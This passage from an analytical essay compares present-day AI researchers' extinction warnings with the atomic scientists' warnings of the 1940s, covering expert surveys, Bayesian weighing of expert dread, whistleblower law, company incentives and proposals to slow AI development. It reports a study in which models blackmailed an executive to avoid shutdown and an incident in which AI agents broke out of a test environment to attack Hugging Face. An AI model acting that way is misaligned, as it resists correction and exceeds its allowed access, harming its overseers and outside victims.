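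All eight members of the General Advisory Committee who were present advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. Six of them wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to develop it. They believed the "extreme dangers to mankind" wholly outweighed any military advantage, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the promise to depend on the Soviet response, but they called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

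This is the closest case to the present one, because the committee was warning about something that did not exist and might never work. Nobody in 1949 had a workable design. The members were about as credible as scientists can be, and they had direct access to the officials who would decide. On 31 January 1950, Truman still ordered the work to go ahead. Gordon Arneson, who had written the War Department memorandum about Szilard's petition, was at the meeting and recalled that Truman asked only whether the Russians could do it. When his advisers said yes, Truman replied that there was no choice.

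Yet this advice was secret too. It shows that credibility and access were not enough inside the government, but we can't tell from it what a public campaign might have done. In September 2026, by contrast, Coxon had an enormous audience but no ruined city to show it. Nobody in the 1940s was in that position, which is one reason to be wary of predicting his success or failure from that of the atomic scientists.

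### A danger that physicists could calculate

The Manhattan Project's one fear of total extinction was that a test might ignite the atmosphere, and Bethe could settle it by calculation, without waiting for a disaster. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller confirmed his result in a formal report, LA-602. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the report to 1946, after the first test, so it couldn't have reassured anyone beforehand.

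Air is mostly nitrogen, and at high enough temperatures nitrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. For a fire to spread this way, each patch of burning air has to heat the next one enough to ignite it. But very hot air also loses energy quickly as radiation. The three physicists compared the two and found that, at every temperature, the air would lose at least about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained. No bomb then planned could have heated enough air to the temperature where the margin was thinnest.

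A margin of 1.6 is not large when human survival is at stake, and the three physicists thought more work was highly desirable. Physicists have also been wrong about which reactions mattered. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked what one form of lithium would do. But those who feared that the air would burn could check the same equations as those who didn't. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above roughly three in a million. Bethe objected that there had never been any odds to consider, because the reaction was impossible.

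Hubinger's 10% is more than 30,000 times Compton's supposed limit, but it doesn't come from equations. The danger depends on what a superintelligence would want, how well people could correct it and what it could do if they failed, and nobody knows how to calculate any of these. So the best anyone can do is ask experts what they think.

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest published survey of this kind in late 2023, and 2,778 researchers who had published at the main AI conferences and journals answered at least some of the questions. The median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5%. That makes Hubinger and Irving more worried than most of their field, but not by enough to call them cranks. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to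 outcomes as bad as extinction.

The median rose to 10% when the survey asked specifically about extinction or loss of power because humans could not control advanced AI. That can't be more likely than AI causing such a disaster in any way at all. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain a little of the gap, but it mostly suggests that many respondents were expressing a feeling as a number.

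More discussion doesn't seem to bring the estimates together either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting ordinary world events, argue about such risks for months. At the end, the specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4%. The specialists' estimate may be higher because they know the subject, or because people who expect AI to be dangerous tend to become specialists in its dangers.

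A smaller survey by Severin Field, published in 2025, examined why experts disagree. Its 111 respondents fell roughly into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety. Learning about the danger might make people worry, but it's equally possible that only worried people bother to learn them. Even so, 78% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

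### How far a warning should move a listener

Suppose a listener who has never thought much about the subject gives a 5% chance that the danger is real, and then hears that experts are frightened. How much she should change her mind depends on how often experts would be frightened if there were nothing to fear.

Say that experts would voice dread in 80% of the worlds where the danger is real and in 40% of the worlds where it isn't. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the listener starts by thinking that the danger is real in 50. Experts voice dread in 40 of those. The danger is unreal in the other 950, and experts voice dread in 380 of them. She now knows that she is in one of the 420 worlds with frightened experts, so the chance that the danger is real is

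40 ÷ (40 + 380) = 9.5%.

Her estimate has almost doubled, and she still thinks the experts are probably wrong. Her response is neither stupid nor callous, because it follows from the 40%, and that figure isn't absurd. Experts could be frightened without good reason because worried people choose to work on AI safety, because they mostly talk to each other, or, as their critics say, because fear helps sell the product.

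Hiroshima was far stronger evidence because a useless bomb would not have destroyed a city in any of the 950 worlds. Experts' dread would also be much stronger evidence if they rarely voiced it without cause. If they voiced it in only 4% of the safe worlds, hearing it would raise the listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 5% to about 51%. Someone who wants the public to take AI researchers seriously should therefore spend less time showing how frightened they are and more time showing that they would not be frightened if AI were safe. A researcher helps to show this by saying what evidence would calm him down, and by calming down when it arrives.

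Each additional frightened expert should persuade a listener less if the experts rely on the same arguments. If ten experts had reached their views independently, and each moved her as much as the first, she would end up at about 98%. But Coxon, Hubinger and Thomas have all worked at the same company and presumably know the same arguments. If one is mistaken, the others have probably made the same mistake, so hearing from all three should move her only a little more than hearing from one.

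The 9.5% is an estimate of how likely the danger is to be real, and it doesn't settle what to do about it. Most people would not board a plane with a 9.5% chance of crashing, or even a 5% chance. The listener could remain unconvinced by the experts and still decide that somebody ought to slow the companies down.

### Does the Hugging Face attack count as a demonstration?

Events might be better evidence than dread. For years, people who worry about AI had predicted something like the July attack on Hugging Face, and critics used to reply that such things happened only in contrived experiments. In 2025, for example, Anthropic put 16 models in charge of email at invented companies and found that some would blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. A sceptic could answer that the researchers had written a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. Nobody scripted the attack on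 Hugging Face, and the victim was a real company.

Sceptics can still reasonably reply that the agents were taking a hacking test and trying to do what it rewarded, and that they did it in the wrong place because the test environment was badly sealed. On this reading it was an ordinary engineering failure, and the remedy is to seal the environment better. The agents showed no sign of wanting to harm people in general. They were also caught, and going from breaking into a company's servers to killing eight billion people would require many more steps.

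Both readings can be partly right, since the incident bears on some of the experts' claims and not on others. It is good evidence that AI agents will pursue a goal in ways their makers did not intend, and that a leading company can fail to contain them. It is weak evidence about whether a much more capable system would want something incompatible with human survival. The listener might think that an incident like this was 90% likely if superintelligence would be deadly and 60% likely if it wouldn't, since careless testing could happen either way. Her estimate that superintelligence would be deadly would then rise from 9.5% to about 13.6%. These percentages are invented, like the earlier ones. A second break-in of the same kind would move her even less, because she would already know that such things happen.

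The Franck group's proposed island demonstration would have been far more informative than anything AI researchers can show, because an atomic bomb explodes the same way over an empty desert as over a city. A superintelligence that really tried to kill everyone would be too dangerous to stage, so they can show only earlier steps, such as an agent escaping from a test or hiding what it is doing, and then argue about how far those steps lead.

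### When the date passes

A warning without proof can become more convincing if it includes a date, because the public can then check it. The Franck Report predicted that, unless nations reached an agreement, other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. Groves expected the Soviet Union to take up to twenty. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb just over four years after Hiroshima. But being right did little to help the scientists, because that test also prompted the push for the hydrogen bomb, which Oppenheimer's committee failed to stop.

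Other predicted dates passed without the predicted disaster. In December 1960 the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow told a meeting of American scientists that if the arms race continued, some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years at most. The arms race continued and no such explosion came. His warning may well have been reasonable, given how close the world came to war over Cuba in 1962, but because he had called the outcome certain, he could not later defend the warning as one about a serious risk.

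Geoffrey Hinton has a similar problem. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years. He added that it might take ten, which people who repeat the story usually leave out. The ten years are nearly up and hospitals still hire radiologists. His prediction about medicine has no direct bearing on whether AI will cause extinction, but it is natural to bring it up when he now says that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is not unreasonable.

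The warning now most at risk of being discredited by its date is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In the scenario, AI becomes superhuman during 2027, and in one of the two endings it kills nearly everyone in 2030. They presented this as one plausible course and have since changed their own estimates, but if 2027 ends without a superintelligence, many people will remember only the title.

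How much a passed date should count against a forecaster depends on how likely he said the disaster was by then. Suppose Hubinger's estimate of the chance that everybody dies within a decade is exactly 10%, and a listener thinks it equally likely that he is right and that there is no danger at all. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, he is right in 500, and everybody dies in 50 of those. If she is alive in 2036, she must be in one of the other 950, and he is right in 450 of them. Her confidence in him should fall only from 50% to about 47%. If he had said that everyone would certainly be dead by then, it should fall to zero.

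Few people will do this calculation. Many will remember that a man from Anthropic said AI would kill them by 2036, and they will conclude that he was a crank. Coxon will face this sooner, because he spoke of the end of this decade. Their successors will have the same problem. Nobody would be alive to look back on an extinction warning that came true, so even if every such warning gave an accurate probability, the public record would contain only false alarms.

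Perhaps without meaning to, the Franck group gave people a way to check their warning before the war they feared. They predicted when other countries would catch up, which people could live to see, but not when war would come. An AI researcher could do the same by naming the year in which he expects AI systems to improve themselves without human help, or the year by which he expects one to make a serious attempt to escape human control. If those years passed without these events, people would have a fair reason to trust him less, and he could explain what he had got wrong.

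## What changes when the employer is a competing company and not a state?

An AI researcher who wants to point to a specific sign of danger, such as a model that hides what it is doing, needs to be free to disclose it. The evidence will probably turn up first in a company's private records, which he has signed a contract to keep confidential. The atomic scientists had a similar problem with the United States government, which could send them to prison. A company can't imprison a researcher, but it can cost him a great deal of money, and it has rivals who would want to read the records.

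### How the government kept physicists quiet

General Groves ran the Manhattan Project on the rule that people should know only what they needed for their own job. Most of the workers who enriched uranium at Oak Ridge learned what it was for from the news about Hiroshima. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer insisted on a weekly meeting where the scientists could discuss the whole problem, but censors read their letters home. The rule also made it hard for people at different sites to object together. Szilard sent his petition to Edward Teller at Los Alamos, but Teller said Oppenheimer told him not to circulate it.

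Secrecy even covered a person's reasons for leaving. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) quotes Franck's warning that secrecy would become intolerable if it set the scientists' consciences against "our loyalty to the oath of secrecy".

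The secrecy outlasted the war. The May-Johnson bill, which the scientists helped to defeat in the autumn of 1945, would have punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. They preferred the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which favoured sharing scientific information. But a spying case broke in February 1946 and, Garisto notes, led to changes in the secrecy provisions. Under the final Act, almost everything about making bombs or their fuel was "restricted data" from the moment somebody thought of it, even if no official had marked it secret. Anyone who passed it on with reason to believe it would be used against the United States faced up to ten years in prison, and could face execution if they meant to injure the country.

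Those penalties applied to disclosing facts, so a physicist could still say in public that he was frightened. But he needed a security clearance to do the work, which gave the government influence over the opinions he expressed. The Act required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people who would have access to restricted data. In 1948 a congressional committee called the physicist Edward Condon, who had advised the senators behind the Act, "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". The Atomic Energy Commission cleared him a few months later, but the accusation was already public.

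In December 1953, the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance and sent him a list of charges. Most concerned his ties to Communists in the 1930s and early 1940s, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and kept opposing it after Truman decided to develop it. The hearing took place in April and May 1954. The commission's lawyer had read secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI had listened to Oppenheimer's phone calls with them. The three-man board found him loyal and discreet but voted 2 to 1 against restoring his clearance, partly because his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbed the majority. The commission agreed by 4 to 1 on 29 June, the day before the clearance would have expired anyway. Its majority said they were judging his character and associations, not his opinion of the weapon.

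In 2022 the US Secretary of Energy annulled the 1954 decision to revoke Oppenheimer's security clearance because the process had been unfair. The decision had never stopped him from speaking. He still ran a research institute in Princeton and could give any lecture he liked. But he no longer saw secret documents, so what he knew went out of date and the government had no use for his advice on weapons. Every other physicist with a clearance could see that he had lost his for opposing a weapon, even though the government had asked for his advice and he had given it in secret.

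### What a company can take away

Frontier labs pay their staff partly in shares. These usually vest, or become the employee's property, in stages over several years, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. If the company is private, employees also have to wait for it to arrange a sale before they can sell their shares, and it can decide who takes part. So employees have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the company even if nobody threatens them.

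In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise, or risk losing shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his stake at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage, and he kept the shares. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to vested shares, but Vox then published company documents that contained it and carried his signature. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 one of its co-founders said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

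In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that whistleblower laws didn't help because they protect people who report crimes, while much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked the companies to stop forbidding criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board and regulators, and not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

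An employee can also lose her job without outsiders knowing why. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections were unrelated to the firing. She denies the accusation. Either side may be telling the truth, but colleagues who were thinking of raising their own objections will have noticed the timing.

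Researchers who leave also lose inside access, as Oppenheimer did when the government revoked his security clearance in 1954. The strongest models and the computers needed to study them are inside a few companies, which publish less than they used to. Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges*, written after the film *Oppenheimer* came out, already criticized companies for restricting what their researchers could share. Coxon knew in September 2026 what Anthropic was training, but in a year or two he will have to rely on news reports for that information.

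### Protection for people who report danger

The most relevant law in force is California's SB 53. It protects employees of large AI developers who report a catastrophic risk, defined as one of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A warning about extinction would meet that threshold, but warnings about smaller problems, which might help prevent extinction, may not. If an engineer at OpenAI had noticed a hole in the test environment in early July, she would have struggled to argue that more than 50 people might die because of it. SB 53 also covers only people whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so it would probably not have covered Coxon, who worked on pretraining. It protects reports to managers and officials, but not posts on X.

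A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect AI company employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal employees have had that protection for decades. The engineer with the leaky test environment would have a much better case under the bill, but she would still have to show that the danger was specific. A general fear of superintelligence might not qualify.

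Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, introduced the bill in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) listed it as still pending on 5 November. Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had also put nearly the same protections into an amendment to the annual defence bill, because Congress almost always passes that bill. But in July 2026 a Senate motion to begin debating the defence bill got only 50 of the 60 votes it needed, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported no further progress by early November. So a researcher at a frontier lab who gave a warning had less legal protection than a clerk at the Department of Energy, although she was in far less danger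 of prison than a physicist had been in 1946.

### Saying it while employed

The four OpenAI employees of 2024 stayed anonymous, but Hubinger, Thomas and Marks backed Coxon under their own names in September 2026. Competition explains part of the change. In the 1940s only one American employer hired people to design atomic bombs, so a physicist who lost its trust had nowhere else to do the work. A researcher pushed out of OpenAI can apply to Anthropic. Both companies need good researchers, so a public quarrel with staff would hurt either one.

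These three also work for a company whose chief executive says similar things, so agreeing with Coxon was not very rebellious. It would have been harder for a current employee to say that Anthropic should stop training its next model. The replies that made the news did not call for that, and Coxon had already resigned when he made his accusations.

Confidentiality terms also restrict facts more than feelings. An employee can post that he is terrified without giving away a trade secret, but he can't post the test results that terrified him. So the public hears a lot about employees' fear and little about what caused it. After the war, the physicists could likewise describe their fear of the next bomb but not its design, though they could point to Hiroshima to show why they were afraid.

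### Is doom good for business?

Critics often accuse AI researchers who warn about AI of doing so to sell it, an accusation that the physicists who warned about the bomb did not face.

The crude form of the accusation is that the companies know there is no danger and are lying to attract attention. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists a "marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one reading of Anthropic's warnings before taking them at face value. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* confirms that Anthropic has confidentially filed draft papers for an IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Another form is that the companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. This does happen. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that put American tobacco under federal regulation, and its smaller rivals,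 who expected to suffer more, called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has "groomed" the public for years to believe in super-smart men whose inventions no one else can understand. These men then imply that AI is so dangerous precisely because their genius produced it. Ball thinks they have been so successful that they now seem to believe it themselves. He objects to journalists treating Coxon and Hubinger as people who must know best because they make the technology, and he says the real argument is about this framing, not anyone's probability estimates.

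The financial evidence doesn't clearly support either side. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September, while its leaders were warning about catastrophe. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Such warnings don't seem to scare investors away, but the models were also improving and customers were paying for them, which is enough to explain the prices. The share sales are even harder to interpret. Staff may have sold because they expected a catastrophe, doubted the company, or wanted money to buy a house.

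The listing fits poorly with the crude theory. Companies normally try to keep their staff quiet before an IPO, because stray public statements can cause trouble with the regulator and later lawsuits from investors. An employee who announces that the company has no plan to make its future product safe is going against the usual advice to stay quiet.

People who gave up money to speak are better evidence. Thomas offered to burn his equity, but making the offer cost him nothing. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million before he knew that OpenAI would back down, and Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested. It is hard to believe that either was advertising for the company he had left. That doesn't weaken Ball's argument, though, because he can accept that frightened researchers are sincere and still say that they have absorbed a flattering story about their own importance.

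Another weakness in Ball's argument is that the story is older than the industry he blames for it. He himself mentions the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Geoffrey Irving's last post was at a government institute, not a company. Ball could answer that the companies took over an existing story and made it famous, and he does say that they drew on a long history of tales about intelligent machines. That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether the fear is reasonable.

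Anthropic's defenders point out that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been consistent. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, saanyaojha notes that he gave the same warnings when OpenAI was clearly ahead, while Anthropic was catching up, and now that Anthropic leads. That counts against the idea that he wants regulation only to protect a lead. But a company known for caution can profit from that reputation whether it is ahead or behind, and Amodei has written that he wanted to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". Marketing is a poor explanation for why individual researchers are afraid, but a better one for why a company is comfortable letting them say so.

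### Who can say stop

Szilard knew whom to petition because the government owned the bomb. On 10 August 1945, Truman ordered that nobody drop another one without his express authority. A column in Mint calls public ownership "the single most crucial fact" separating the two cases, because private companies started, funded and carried out the quest for AI with no government in charge.

a16z, an investment firm, turns this into a thought experiment. A private company called McBombalds has built the atomic bomb, and Oppenheimer telephones to say that he and the board are not comfortable with its use on Japanese cities. The government may have conditional access only. It is a funny picture, and it seems meant to make such a company look presumptuous, but the Franck group would have been delighted to work there. Scientists who agree with their employer can get more done at a company that is able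 to refuse. If they disagree with it, they have less to appeal to, since nobody elected the board.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of frontier labs with an American president, who alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons. Altman and Amodei are also individuals whose decisions could eventually harm millions of people. She thinks the comparison is useful because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person that much responsibility. Members of Congress have tried to limit the president's power to launch first, most Americans are uncomfortable with that power, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

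She also says where it fails. A president's order could kill multitudes in half an hour, whereas a chief executive releases a product, and the harm she has in mind comes later, when other people use it maliciously. Nobody can call back a missile, but a company can sometimes withdraw a model after release. However, the extinction Hubinger fears might happen too quickly for that, and it might begin inside the company before any release. A chief executive also has less power to prevent harm than a president, who can prevent an attack by deciding not to launch it, because other companies may still build the model he decides against.

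An interviewer asked Altman whether he would press a red button that paused OpenAI and all its competitors until AI was safe. The Mint column reports that the one clear phrase in his answer was "We'll need things like antitrust exemptions", and concludes that he is "a lawyered-up billionaire". The complaint about his tone may be fair, but American competition law does generally forbid rivals to agree to limit what they produce, because such agreements are usually made to raise prices. The physicists needed nobody's permission to agree among themselves, though they also had less to agree about because none of them owned a competing business.

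Governments can still overrule the companies. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to remove its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from public access, and it asked OpenAI to limit the release of another family of models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The administration lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Members of both parties asked what legal basis it had for them. The state did exercise power over a frontier lab, but the intervention was improvised and lasted less than a month.

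Congress has considered making that power permanent. The Frontier Act, introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, told Saxena he hoped for a hearing in November (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By 1 December his Democratic co-author was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

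### The promise to slow down

The idea of pacing AI development was circulating before Coxon resigned, and an open letter of July 2026 was titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, four days after the resignation, the head of Coxon's former company took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing the risks has time to catch up. Amodei, whose own company is in the race, also wrote that a race driven by commercial incentives makes those risks worse.

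Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, gave two main reasons for slowing AI development. AI systems were increasingly able to help develop better AI systems, which could carry progress beyond what people understand and control. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* sets out the three steps he proposed. Each company would let independent evaluators work inside it. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked development. Democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian ones where they could, though compliance would be hard to verify.

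Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Altman agreed with the essay and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI on similar terms. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei. The equivalent in 1945 would have been Groves joining the scientists, but the government still said no. On 14 September Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and he called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A Chinese state newspaper that Alberto quotes described the proposal as a way to hold China back.

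So far, outsiders can check only the first promise, which Anthropic has begun to keep. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

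The terms matter because Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms than METR. SecureBio, which is checking the part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval before it publishes anything.

Some critics think that even METR's terms are nearly worthless. In September, before the details were public, SE Gyges (2026) answered "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges argues that METR is too small and that its staff are too close to the people they would be checking. METR has partly admitted the second point by disclosing "strong social ties" between some of its staff and AI company employees. The main objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it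 likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss the government supervisors to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators.

The published terms address some of this, because Anthropic has no veto over the findings, and a veto would have made the exercise pointless. They don't address the complaint about power, since METR can tell the public that Anthropic is going too fast but can't make it slow down. The exercise may still help with the problem of dread without evidence, because six outsiders can now look at what frightens the staff and say whether it frightens them too.

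It is much harder to tell whether Anthropic has actually slowed down. A company can delay one model and hurry another, and it can claim that any release would have come sooner without the new policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei turned to principles for legislation and the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. He also rejected the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like rolling dice, arguing that the risk depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. If he is right, despair is a mistake, but a few chief executives are also deciding how much risk everyone else faces, which is what worries Gibbons.

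### A product people like

Unlike the atomic bomb, AI has customers. Many Americans were grateful for the bomb because they credited it with ending the war, but they didn't use it in their daily lives. People who hear that AI might kill them have often used it that morning, perhaps to write a difficult letter, and it probably helped.

AI companies sell their products to the public, and using those products makes the warning harder to believe. A chatbot that plans a holiday and gets the museum's opening hours wrong doesn't seem like an early version of something that could kill eight billion people. Such experiences are poor evidence about superintelligence, but they are vivid and happen every day. The physicists didn't face this problem, because the public had no everyday experience of using atomic bombs.

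Slowing down AI would also hurt ordinary people in ways they would notice. Amodei began his September essay with the benefits of AI before turning to the dangers. He wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself had survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Asking for a delay in AI could therefore mean asking some patients to wait longer for cures, whereas people who wanted to stop the hydrogen bomb were not asking anyone to go without medicine.

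Customers can also contest a loss of access. When the export controls cut off public access to Anthropic's two models in June, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech sued in federal court.

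## What changes when more people can build it?

A customer who loses access to one company's model can usually buy a similar one from a rival. A researcher's refusal to build such a model therefore has less effect, because a rival can build it without her. In the spring of 1939, a handful of physicists may have been able to prevent the atomic bomb by refusing to work on it, because so few people knew how to make one. The same claim is usually made about the atomic scientists in general, but it is much less true of those on the Manhattan Project.

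### How few people built the bomb

The Manhattan Project employed about 129,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and roughly two-thirds of them were construction workers. Turnover was high, so perhaps half a million people worked on it at some point, and almost any one of them could have quit without delaying the bomb.

Far fewer were scientists. Los Alamos had somewhat over 2,000 laboratory staff in 1945, even counting soldiers and technicians, and about 250 people worked under Farrington Daniels when he polled the Chicago scientists that July. Nobody has counted how many people could have stopped the project by refusing to work, and the number must have changed over time. By July 1945 a strike in Chicago wouldn't have stopped it, because the Chicago laboratory had finished its main work. The uranium bomb's design was so simple that Los Alamos didn't test one before Hiroshima.

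In March 1939, physicists knew about fission but not yet whether it released neutrons, which could split more nuclei and keep a chain reaction going. Weart found in *Scientists with a secret* that only two groups were then doing the experiment to find out, one in Paris and one at Columbia University in New York. The papers that reported the answer had eight authors in total.

The war later brought the experts together. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina describe how refugees from Central Europe joined a young generation of American physicists, and how the government could then draw almost everyone with the relevant talent into one project. They point out that AI researchers work for many employers who want different things.

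### How many people could build advanced AI

The 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues gives a rough idea of the field's size. Its 2,778 respondents were about 15% of those invited, which implies that about 18,500 people had published at six leading venues in a single year. The field has grown since, and one conference, NeurIPS, received more than 21,000 papers in 2025.

Frontier labs employ fewer people. In 2025 OpenAI had about 3,000 staff, Google DeepMind roughly 6,000, and Anthropic between 1,000 and 2,500. These rough figures are out of date, and many of the staff sell the product or run the computers. The companies don't publish how many could lead the training of a new model, but it is probably hundreds at each.

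About five companies are at the frontier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores from an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47. OpenAI, Google and Meta score between them, and Elon Musk's xAI would be a fifth frontier company.

Behind them are the developers of open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and change it, and the developer can't take it back. Researchers measure how far these models lag by how long ago a closed model reached the same score. In September Mozilla put the lag at about four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The latest estimate is from 3 December, when Raschka (2026)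 found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

How far open models trail closed ones depends on the test. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at financial research, but Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in hacking skills. According to Tom's Hardware, the gap could grow to nine months. Three to seven months is therefore a fair summary for now, but it could soon be too low.

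The main reason it might grow is a shortage of chips. Thousands of researchers know how to train a large model, but few can get the computers. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, mostly to Nvidia's designs and with machines from one Dutch company, ASML. After the United States tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese firms, the Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly postponed releases. This bottleneck may not last. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points to smuggled chips, better algorithms and the chance that Chinese companies will learn to make their own advanced chips.

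Followers may also depend on the leaders more than the lag suggests. Many people believe that Chinese labs have relied on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, though several of the labs deny it. If they have, the four-month lag shows how fast they can follow a leader, and they might need much longer to make the same progress alone.

### What one resignation changes

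Suppose a researcher resigns because she thinks her work makes extinction more likely. The company will try to hire somebody else, so her leaving doesn't undo everything she would have done. Her replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if she refused. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect of quitting = her contribution × the chance that nobody fills the gap.

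A person who raises the risk of extinction by one in a million causes 8,200 expected deaths, provided that nobody else would have done the work. If there is a 90% chance that an equally good replacement would have done it, her resignation prevents

8,200 × 0.1 = 820 expected deaths.

That is a tenth of the original figure, but still a lot for one letter of resignation.

A replacement usually makes up for only part of the loss. The company may need months to find and train somebody, and the person it hires has usually left another job, so some post in the field probably stays empty. People who leave together are harder to replace than people who leave one at a time, which is one reason for staff to write joint letters. But if a more reckless person takes the job, her resignation could make things worse.

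The same discount applies to the good that people do by staying, though it is tempting to apply it only to the harm. A safety researcher whose work saves 8,200 expected lives adds only 820 by keeping her job if there is a 90% chance that the company would otherwise hire someone just as good.

The formula also covers only results. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could have a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George hates such weapons, but if he refuses, a keener man will take the job and get more done. Judged by consequences alone, he should accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out that George is responsible for what he does himself in a way that he isn't for what the other man does. If Williams is right, a researcher may have a good reason to quit even when somebody else will immediately replace her.

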